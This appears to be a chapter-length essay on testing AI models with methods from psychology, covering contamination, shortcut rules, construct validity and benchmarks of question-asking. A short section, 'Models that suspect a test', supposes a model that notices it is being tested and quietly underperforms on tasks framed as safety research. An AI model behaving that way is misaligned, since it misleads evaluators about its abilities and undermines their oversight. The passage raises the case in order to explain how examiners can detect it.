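Mitchell, who helped to create PotARCin, thinks that AI researchers should test models the way psychologists test animals and babies. She proposed six principles in a lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2025, and Mitchell published them in AI Magazine in 2026. In plain words, they are:

1. Beware of your own tendency to see human traits in the subject. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
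2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments to test the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether the ability carries over to new ones.
4. Try to find out how the subject produces its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and publish results that go against your hypothesis.

Mitchell considers control experiments perhaps the most important part of testing, and says AI researchers largely neglect them. Her example from infant research shows that one control may not settle a question. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet struggle to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached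 the top, but not when the hinderer pushed it to the bottom. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the infants' choices seemed to follow the bounce. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly between the two puppets. Hamlin, who led the 2007 study, replied in 2015 that the changes might have made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024 a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

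### Questions a model has seen before

Language models train on enormous amounts of text, which gives them a source of help that Hans lacked. If that text included the test questions, a problem called data contamination, the model may be recalling their answers. A model can also work out an answer from similar questions and answers, without having the general ability the test is for. Subbarao Kambhampati, another computer scientist, calls this approximate retrieval.

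Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they change the questions. A good change produces a question unlike anything on the internet but makes no difference to someone who has the ability. Researchers have argued about such changes since *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 university students. One test used letter-string analogies, a kind of puzzle that Douglas Hofstadter invented. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. GPT-3 did better overall than the students, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that it could reason by analogy.

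In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied by telling the solver to use a scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b, so the letter after y is l. The puzzle requires the same reasoning as before, but the familiar order of the letters no longer helps.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this control more widely. They made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and alphabets of symbols such as % and &. They gave the puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, always showing the alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became stranger, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

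The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters or put distracting letters between them. People solved only 36% of the puzzles with one such complication, and their accuracy also dropped when the alphabet consisted of symbols. So strange alphabets can lower people's accuracy, but people still did well with them on the kinds of puzzles they could already solve reliably.

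Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. In a simple one, the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a blank. The original puzzles always had the blank in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position. In a separate version, they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original puzzles | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
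|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The models scored almost ten points higher than people on the original puzzles but almost thirty points lower when the blank moved. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when Lewis and Mitchell checked, so it hadn't simply misread the format. The models may have done better with the blank at the end because the answer was then the next thing to write, and they were trained to predict what comes next. Swapping digits for symbols made almost no difference, which suggests the models weren't relying on memorised digits.

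A later model, GPT-5.2, did depend on the digits in another kind of puzzle. Researchers usually give ARC grids to models as rows of numbers, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The choice of numbers is arbitrary, so PotARCin replaced each digit with a symbol. In two runs each, GPT-5.2 solved 77% and 81% of the public evaluation puzzles from the first version of ARC with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had tied the model's skill to the usual numbers. The experiment was preliminary, and rows of symbols might be harder to read for some other reason, but the drop suggests that ordinary ARC scores overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar material.

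The surest way to avoid contamination is to write new questions. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, did this for ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles that has been public since 2023. Each puzzle tests one of 16 basic ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same ideas, then reviewed them by hand. Eight models that anyone can download averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination may explain part of this gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, the new counting puzzles show the count as coloured stripes drawn over the grid, while the old ones usually used separate bars.

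### Right answers from unintended rules

A model that has never seen a question can still use a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the test but is unrelated to the ability being tested. The pupil who adds whenever a problem contains "altogether" is using one, and so was Hans when he watched faces. Because shortcuts produce right answers, the score can't show whether a model used one.

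Some of the researchers behind PotARCin looked for shortcuts in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They gave three models the original ConceptARC puzzles as rows of numbers. For each of the 480 test grids, the model had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. They then judged whether the rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that also fitted the examples, or a rule that didn't fit them. They compared the results with rules people had written in an earlier study, after solving the same puzzles as coloured pictures.

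In one puzzle the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a different rule: find the numbers that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right output, even though the numbers are only codes for colours. In another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That worked on every grid in the puzzle, but would fail on a slightly different pile.

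The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares that Beger and colleagues report. They show how often a model produced the right grid after stating the intended rule, and after stating an unintended rule that fitted the examples.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Correct grid after the intended rule | Correct grid after an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
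| o3 | 76% | 73% | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| People | 73% | 91% | – | – |

OpenAI's o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule the designers hadn't intended. Unintended rules were worse than the intended ones as well as less human. Even when one explained all the examples, it led to the right grid only about half the time for o3 and Gemini, and less often for Claude (last column).

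The comparison with people is less certain. The 91% leaves out the 19% of people's correct grids for which Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rule, because the person had written nothing useful or something unclear. If none of those people had the intended rule, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for the models. If they all had it, it would be 93%. The true figure is probably nearer 93%, because a poor description doesn't suggest that a person solved the puzzle by a strange method, but the data can't confirm this.

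People also never saw the numbers. Someone who had to solve the puzzles from rows of digits might well notice that 8 is larger than 3. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They argue that others had taken high scores on the numerical version as proof that models use the same abstract ideas as people, and that the rules the models stated show they often don't.

This analysis works only if the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the rule correctly described the grid the model had produced, even when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules more credible, although a model could also make up a rule to match its grid. The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran the models three times on 48 of the test grids, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only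 a little over half of them.

Mondorf and colleagues used a control that doesn't depend on a model's self-reports. They gave each new puzzle ten test grids instead of three, because a shortcut that happens to work on one grid is unlikely to work on ten. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. In the remaining 70% of puzzles, it solved some grids but failed others that followed the same rule. With a single grid per puzzle, it would have passed many of those. They tested only models that anyone can download, and the strongest proprietary models might be more consistent.

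Researchers have also found shortcuts in text-based tests. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell gives the example of a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, with five of Sunday's kiwis a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but a solver who has learned to use every number in a school problem will subtract the five and get 185. Apple researchers found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this.

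The order of the options can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Lewis and Mitchell looked at earlier data on choosing which of two stories was analogous to a third, and found that GPT-4 was right in 16 of 18 cases when the correct story came first, but only 11 of 18 when it came second. A study described in Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* found that reordering the answers in a multiple-choice benchmark could change the scores of 11 language models.

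### Tests named after general abilities

A score can also overstate a model's ability when the model has neither seen the questions nor used a shortcut. If a test lacks construct validity, a model can do very well on it without having the general ability it is meant to measure. Mitchell warns that a benchmark's name encourages people to infer that ability from the score. A model that beats people on a benchmark named after common sense doesn't necessarily have more common sense than they do. Similarly, a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems has shown great skill at a certain kind of hard problem, but a mathematician also has to notice when a question is badly posed or a method isn't working.

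Exams designed for people carry the additional risk, illustrated by potemkins, that a model may pass without the other abilities that people who pass usually have. A model that passes a medical licensing exam does know a great deal of medicine, but its score doesn't justify the further conclusions that people draw when a doctor passes.

### Failures that hide an ability

Pfungst's method can also show that a failure has some cause other than a lack of understanding. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't look for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think that they do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements. If so, Piaget's test measured the infants' memory or coordination rather than their understanding of objects.

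Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made the same argument about the scrambled alphabets in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They pointed out that these puzzles require more than analogy. To find the letter two places after b in an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to locate b and count, and language models were notoriously bad at counting. When they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, it used the code to find the letters' positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. Without code, it did much worse. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

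This is a good control, but Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They told the version without code to give only the answer but let the version with code reason at length, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that their models could usually name the next letter in a fictional alphabet, so trouble locating letters doesn't obviously explain the failures on the simplest puzzles. However, a model might manage that step alone and still fail when it has to combine it with others.

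By late 2026, the strongest model in a retest no longer showed this failure. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' puzzles to five newer models. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the puzzles with neighbouring letters and 97% of those with letters two places apart. People in the earlier study had solved 51.5% of the puzzles with letters two places apart. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved only 59% and 29.5%, so not all newer models have the skill.

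GPT-5.4's result shows that language models can do these puzzles, which people had reason to doubt in 2024. It is weaker evidence about whether the earlier models could reason by analogy and failed only because they couldn't count. Long and colleagues also used only the scrambled alphabet that Hodel and West had published in 2023, so the models in the retest may have been trained on it.

ConceptARC provides a clearer case of wrong answers hiding an ability, here the ability to work out a puzzle's rule. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, its share of correct grids fell from 76% to 29%, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule fell only from about 57% to 40%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the picture puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could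 identify the rule and still produce the wrong grid.

An unfair comparison with people can have the same effect. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) for "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under equivalent constraints. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen revisited earlier findings that language models were worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and training, but the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training, they consistently did better than the people had.

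The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call such errors anthropocentric bias. Examiners show this bias when they overlook an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as the counting in the letter puzzles, or when they dismiss a method as not really competent only because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf call the second error mechanistic chauvinism. Block had a similar worry about refusing to call Martians intelligent because their minds work differently from ours.

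On new grids, o3's intended rules worked 96% of the time and its strange rules 55%, which largely answers the charge that Beger and colleagues were chauvinistic in favouring the intended rules. Sorting colours by their code numbers is a bad rule for these puzzles whether a person or a model uses it. If the strange rules had worked as well as the intended ones, the case for calling them shortcuts would be much weaker.

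Determined defenders of a model can always blame a failure on another obstacle, and sceptics can always attribute a success to another trick, so both should have to say what result would prove them wrong. For example, if a model fails analogies because it has trouble counting, it should succeed when given help with counting, and also on equally difficult analogies that need no counting. If it still fails, counting doesn't explain the failure.

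### Models that suspect a test

Some recent models say they suspect they are being tested, a difficulty Pfungst didn't face. A model may act differently when it suspects a test, and it may do less than it can without saying so. Suppose a model put less effort into coding tasks whenever the instructions described them as safety research. An examiner who always described them that way would mistake the low score for the limit of the model's ability. To find the gap, the examiner would have to set matched tasks under a different description and compare the scores.

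## Asking informative questions and deciding when to stop

In nearly all the tests described so far, the examiner chose the questions, which helps the test-taker because a question shows what matters. Suppose a teacher says that a hall has seven rows of chairs and asks how many chairs there are. A pupil who understands the problem will ask how many chairs are in each row, which a pupil who has only memorised the multiplication table has no reason to do. To ask good questions, people have to recognise what they don't know and which missing fact would settle the matter. They also have to notice when they know enough to stop.

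### The Questioning Turing Test

*The Questioning Turing Test* (Damassino, 2019) reverses the roles in Turing's game, so that the hidden player, a person or a machine, asks the questions and the judge answers them. The player has to complete an enquiry, such as working out what object the judge has in mind. The judge still has to say whether the player is human, but the player is also scored on "correctness", which is whether it completed the enquiry, and "strategicness", which is how few questions it needed. There is no fixed pass mark, because Damassino compares machines with people who carry out the same enquiry.

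Damassino wanted to keep two kinds of machine from winning undeservedly. Chatbots like ELIZA can seem human by being evasive, but an evasive player never completes the enquiry. Block's lookup machine could complete it by running through every possible question, but it would have to ask far too many.

This defence against Block's machine is weaker than it looks, because the machine could store a good plan instead of every question. If the judge only answers "yes" or "no", the plan needs one opening question, two second questions (one for each answer), four third questions and so on. A plan for twenty questions would contain $2^{20}-1$ entries, or about a million, which would fit on a phone. Block's original table was impossibly large because an examiner could type anything, and yes-or-no answers remove that obstacle. The judge can restore it by announcing the subject only when the test begins,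 since the machine would then need a separate plan for every subject.

Damassino also considers the objection that the new test is redundant because an interrogator in Turing's game could already ask the machine to carry out an enquiry. They could, but interrogators rarely ask for anything so demanding, as the small talk in Jones and Bergen's experiment showed. Another objection is that only good questioners can pass. Plenty of intelligent people are poor questioners, so failing this test, like failing Turing's, is only weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

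### Expected information gain

The number of questions is a crude score, because a lucky guess can end an enquiry at once. Researchers usually prefer to grade each question by how much its answer is likely to tell the asker. They measure the asker's uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If $X$ is the unknown thing and $p(x)$ is the probability the asker gives to each possibility, the entropy is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

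For $N$ equally likely possibilities this is simply $\log_2 N$, so sixteen equally likely objects give 4 bits. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(X)-\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,H(X\mid a)$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $a$, and each counts in proportion to its probability.

If a question splits the sixteen objects in half, either answer leaves eight objects, or 3 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. If the asker instead names a single object, the answer is "yes" one time in sixteen and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise fifteen objects remain, or $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits. The average remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac{15}{16}\times 3.91 \approx 3.66$ bits, so the gain is only about 0.34 bits. An asker who always halves the list needs four questions to identify the object,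 while one who names objects one at a time needs 8.4 on average.

Answers can also be wrong. Suppose the person answering a yes-or-no question makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, and $p$ is the probability that the true answer is "yes". Writing $H_b$ for the entropy of a two-way choice, the gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}_\varepsilon=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon)$$

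The first term is the asker's uncertainty about the answer they will hear, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, the second term is 0.47, so an even split gains $1-0.47=0.53$ bits, about half of what it gains when the answers are reliable.

| Question about sixteen equally likely objects | Gain if answers are always true | Gain if one answer in ten is wrong |
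|---|---|---|
| Is it one of these eight? | 1.00 bit | 0.53 |
| Is it one of these four? | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Is it one of these two? | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Is it this one? | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| A question whose answer the asker could already work out | 0 | 0 |

The gain from a question depends on what the asker already knows, so the same question can be excellent at the start of a game and useless five turns later.

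### Asking or shooting in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turns Battleship into a game for two partners. Four ships, each two to five squares long, lie hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. The Captain sees only the squares revealed so far, and on each turn must decide whether to find out more by asking the Spotter a question or to act by firing at a square. The Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only "yes" or "no", since otherwise the Captain could ask where all the ships are. The Captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

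Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair played six games, taking turns as Captain, for a total of 126 games on 18 boards. Players earned a bonus of 20 cents per hit, minus 10 cents per miss. Spotters answered 92.5% of the questions correctly.

The researchers calculated a question's gain with a program that samples boards consistent with what the Captain has seen. A language model translates the question into a few lines of code, which the program runs on every sampled board. The share of boards on which the code returns "yes" is the $p$ in the formula. After the Spotter answers, the program increases the weight of boards that match the answer ninefold relative to those that don't, because it assumes an error rate of one in ten.

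They then built an add-on for language models out of the same program. It has three parts, which they could switch on separately:

- **Questions:** The language model proposes up to ten questions, and the add-on asks the one with the highest expected gain.
- **Shots:** The add-on fires at the square that is most likely to contain a ship, according to the weighted sample of boards.
- **Decisions:** The add-on compares the chance of a hit now with the chance of a hit after one more answer.

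The last part is a rule for when to stop asking and act. The Captain asks the best available question if

$$0.95\times\big(\text{average best chance of a hit after the answer}\big)\;>\;\text{best chance of a hit now}$$

and shoots otherwise. Suppose the best square has a 40% chance of containing a ship. The Captain could ask a question for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. After a "yes" the best square would have a 70% chance, and after a "no" 30%. The average is 50%, and $0.95\times50\%=47.5\%$, so the Captain should ask. If the best square already had a 49% chance and the average after the question were still 50%, the Captain should shoot.

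The Captain is free to ignore an answer, so an answer can't reduce the average chance of hitting with the next shot. Without the 5% discount, the rule would therefore recommend asking whenever any question might lead to a better shot. The rule looks only one turn ahead and doesn't account for how many questions are left.

Grand and colleagues tested GPT-4o (2024), Llama-4-Scout (2025) and GPT-5 (2025). Each version played 54 games, with GPT-5 always as Spotter. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares that the Captain found, and a perfect score is 1. The highest possible gain per question is 0.531 bits. A useless question has an expected gain of zero.

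| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Gain per question (bits) | Useless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% |
| Program that only shoots | 0.614 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout, add-on picks questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout, add-on picks shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.266 | 14.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout, full add-on | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.490 | 0% |
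| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, full add-on | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.513 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% |

People seldom asked useless questions, but their average question gained only about two thirds of the possible information. GPT-5 asked about as many questions as people did and gained more information from each. The two weaker models used nearly all their questions, mostly at the start of the game, and wasted about one in six. With the decision rule, they still used nearly all their questions but spread them over the game. This makes sense in Battleship, where the only drawback of asking a question is having fewer left for later.

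The second row of the table shows that a Captain can have a good targeting score without being good at asking questions. A program that never asked anything, and always fired at the square most likely to be a hit in its sample of boards, did as well as people. Among people, the pairs who asked more questions did score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but keener players might both ask more and aim more carefully.

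Grand and colleagues also compared Captains by pairing games on the same board and counting whoever sank all the ships in fewer shots as the winner. Llama-4-Scout beat people 8% of the time without the add-on and 82% with it. Its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0% to 67%, at about a hundredth of GPT-5's cost. These weren't live matches, and the models had a slightly more accurate Spotter than the people, but neither difference could account for such a large change.

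### Whether the skill belongs to the model

Llama-4-Scout can clearly play Battleship well with the add-on, but it is less clear how much of the skill comes from Llama. When the add-on picked only the questions, the gain per question nearly doubled, but the targeting score rose by 0.026. When it picked only the shots, the score rose by 0.318. Most of the improvement therefore came from calculating where to shoot, which the add-on can do without a language model.

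The program that only shoots scored 0.614, and using the answers to Llama's own questions raised this to 0.685. Using the best of up to ten questions that Llama proposed raised it to 0.741, and the decision rule raised it to 0.764. So Llama can come up with good questions, but it often can't tell which of them are good. In the psychologists' terms, Llama has some competence that its performance without help doesn't show.

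The add-on also depended on a program, written by the researchers, that generates every kind of board the game allows. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that such a program is easy to write for Battleship and would be harder to write elsewhere. Outside games, much of the difficulty of asking a good question is thinking of what might be true, and here the researchers had done that for the model. I would credit the combined system with the capability, but this is weak evidence that Llama understands what it is asking about.

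The same approach worked in a version of the game *Guess Who?* in which the player has eight yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 characters. Identifying a character takes 6.6 bits, so eight well-chosen questions are more than enough. The approach raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. Choosing the question with the highest expected gain is an old idea from Bayesian experimental design, a field of statistics. Deepro Choudhury and colleagues also applied it to language models in *BED-LLM* (2026).

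If the skill were trained into the model itself, success could be credited to the model alone rather than partly to an add-on. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training language models to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected gain. The skill didn't carry over to a task left out of the training. An earlier project trained models to imitate only the predictions of a similar program, and reported that the benefit did carry over to new subjects. Deciding what to ask may be harder to generalise than deciding what to believe, though the two projects also differed in other ways.

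GPT-5 is better evidence that a model can have the skill itself. The add-on for questions and shots raised its targeting score only from 0.716 to 0.722, and Grand and colleagues suggest that the model may already do something equivalent when it reasons.

### Finding the missing fact

In Battleship almost any information about the ships is useful. Most problems have a more specific goal, and a question can be informative without being relevant to it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether models could find the one fact that a problem lacked. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. It can choose from three options:

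- No question is needed.
- Ask how many eggs Janet had at first.
- Ask how many she ate.

Only the second is right, because the problem already states how many she ate.

Li and colleagues treat each problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and a set of rules connecting them. In the Janet problem, the rule is $y=x_0-x_1$, where $x_0$ is the number of eggs at first, $x_1=1$ is the number she ate, and $y$ is the target. A problem is underspecified if the rules and the known values don't determine the target. Every problem in QuestBench is underspecified, but one more fact is always enough to solve it. A solver can find that fact by working backwards, which means looking for a rule that would give the target, seeing which of its inputs are missing, and checking whether other rules could supply them. Someone who can only work forwards from known values could solve the complete problem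 and still not know what to ask when a value is missing.

The four kinds of task included two on school mathematics, one written in words and the other as equations. Another tested logic, with rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The last involved planning how to stack blocks when part of the starting arrangement was unknown. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They chose the right question in over 80% of the mathematics problems but only 40% to 50% of the logic and planning problems. They often failed to pick the question that would complete a problem even when they could solve the complete version.

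Some of the difference between the tasks may come from the number of options. The mathematics problems had three or four options on average, the logic problems 38 and the planning problems 46. Picking at random would score far below 40% on such long lists, so the models had some ability to pick relevant options. But in the planning tasks they seldom chose "not sure", although it was an option.

Later models have improved on some of this. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extended QuestBench to problems that lack up to four facts, and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The mathematics problems in equation form had become so easy that the researchers had to write harder ones, but the logic problems were still difficult. When a logic problem lacked two facts, no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, and when it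 lacked three, none picked the right set more than 20% of the time. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. The models solved the logic problems when given the missing facts, so their mistakes came from choosing what to ask.

Getting an exact set right is a demanding test, but a model that asks one question at a time can recover from a bad start. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was relevant with those in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that eventually gathered enough information differed by less than five percentage points between the two groups. When problems were missing more facts, success depended less on the first few questions and more on whether the model kept asking.

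### Stopping too early and too late

An asker has enough information when all the remaining possibilities give the same answer to the original problem. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it has gills, it must be the shark, and one question is enough. If it has no gills, the asker still has to find out whether it lays eggs and, if it does, whether it has feathers. The number of questions needed therefore depends on the answers.

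The models in this study classified fewer than 1% of the incomplete logic problems as complete, but they underestimated how much was missing. When a problem lacked two facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high, and they often stopped asking questions and answered before they had enough facts to determine the answer.

A score based on final answers can miss that a model stopped asking questions too early, because the model may still guess correctly. In an earlier medical benchmark, a mid-sized model got about 60% to 70% of the cases right before asking anything. Huang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the information a model had gathered was enough to determine the answer, whether or not its answer was correct.

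Conversely, a model can have nearly all the information it needs and not use it. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) gave small models 30 turns to guess which of the world's 40 largest cities another model had in mind. When Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, couldn't see the list of cities, it won 94% of its games if it reasoned step by step before each question, and only 8% if it didn't. Yet even without reasoning, its questions removed an average of 4.95 of the initial 5.32 bits of uncertainty, which leaves between one and two cities. However, because the model couldn't see the list, it had no way of knowing that so few cities were left.

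Pedrozo and colleagues also looked at the questions that models considered while reasoning but didn't ask. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, chose the best of its candidates only about a quarter of the time. This measure is unfair to the model because it scores each candidate by how much it would have gained given the true city, which the model didn't know. The result therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-30B had the same trouble as Llama in Battleship. When the list was visible, the best candidates gained 1.4 bits on average, more than any yes-or-no question can be expected to gain. Naming the right city gains all 5.32 bits in hindsight, but its expected gain at the start of the game is only 0.17 bits, so a sensible player would usually pass over such a question.

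These games tell the player to ask questions, but in ordinary use a model has to notice for itself that a request is unclear. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 deliberate ambiguities. For example, a description might fit several films or contain a factual mistake. At each step, the model could search the web, ask the user or give an answer. Another model played the user and gave a clue whenever the question was useful.

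All eleven models were from 2026. The best, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 39.8%. Qwen3.6-Max completed only 12.3%. It asked about one question for every fourteen tasks, but almost 95% of its questions were good. Tao and colleagues conclude that noticing an ambiguity and asking a good question about it are separate abilities. A prompt that warned the models about ambiguity made them much better at noticing it, but raised the average share of completed tasks only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

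The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that the models got 93.4% of the ambiguous steps right when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed without asking, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Models probably search more at the harder steps, where their guesses would be worse, so these figures don't prove that the extra searching did harm. But it didn't make up for not asking, because the missing fact was often something only the user knew.

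### Questions without a list of possibilities

Expected information gain is useful to examiners because a computer can calculate it for any question. However, a high score on a fixed list may show only that the player can divide lists, not that it understands what is on them. For example, a player who can see a list of forty cities can ask whether the name begins with a letter from A to K. This question splits the list roughly in half and gains almost a full bit, but it requires no knowledge of cities.

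The measure also ignores what the information is for and the burden of getting it. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, while a doctor has to weigh the discomfort and risk of each test. The measure also can't distinguish a mistake from a helpful lie. In one of the Battleship games, the Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the Spotter said "yes", which led the Captain to fire at a square that held part of the green ship.

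The larger problem is that the calculation needs a complete list of possibilities, as Pedrozo and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one. A model had up to 50 questions to identify an everyday object and could ask anything except what the object was. After each answer, another model listed the properties it suggested, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", and rated how strongly it suggested each one. The researchers turned these ratings into probabilities and measured the gain by how much the probabilities changed. A question one standard deviation more informative than average was associated with a 43% shorter game. The measure also closely tracked how quickly people finished their games, so it seems to capture something real. But a misleading answer can also change the probabilities, so the measure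 can count it as informative.

Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, identified the object in 39.4% of the games. Although it could ask anything, 94% of its questions were yes-or-no questions. When Hutson and colleagues allowed only open questions, such as what the object was made of, its success rate rose to 97.4%. An open question can yield more than one bit of information, and the model could evidently ask good ones, but it rarely did so unless required to.

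Questions about the real future are harder still, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and where the price of a bet reflects how likely people think the event is. One was whether anybody would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. For each, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question that the next month's events should answer and that would shift opinion on the main one. Dai and colleagues then found out when the answer to the smaller question became known, and measured how far the price moved at that time. If the price went from $p$ to $p'$, the score is

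$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

A price move from 50% to 60% scores 0.029 bits. If prices reflect sensible beliefs and nothing else moves them at the time, this score, averaged over many questions, equals the average expected information gain.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, scored highest of eight models at 0.016 bits, equivalent to moving a price from 50% to between 57% and 58%. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%, and picking the best moment with hindsight scored 0.129, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%. Only Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 measurably beat random timing. No real forecaster could reach the hindsight score, because some of the largest moves came from surprises.

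The wording of a question greatly affected its score. On the Louvre jewel theft, Claude asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The price jumped when the police arrested two suspects, so Claude's question scored 0.135. The charges came four days later, after the market had already reacted to the news, so DeepSeek's question was about the right event but told people almost nothing new, and it scored 0.002.

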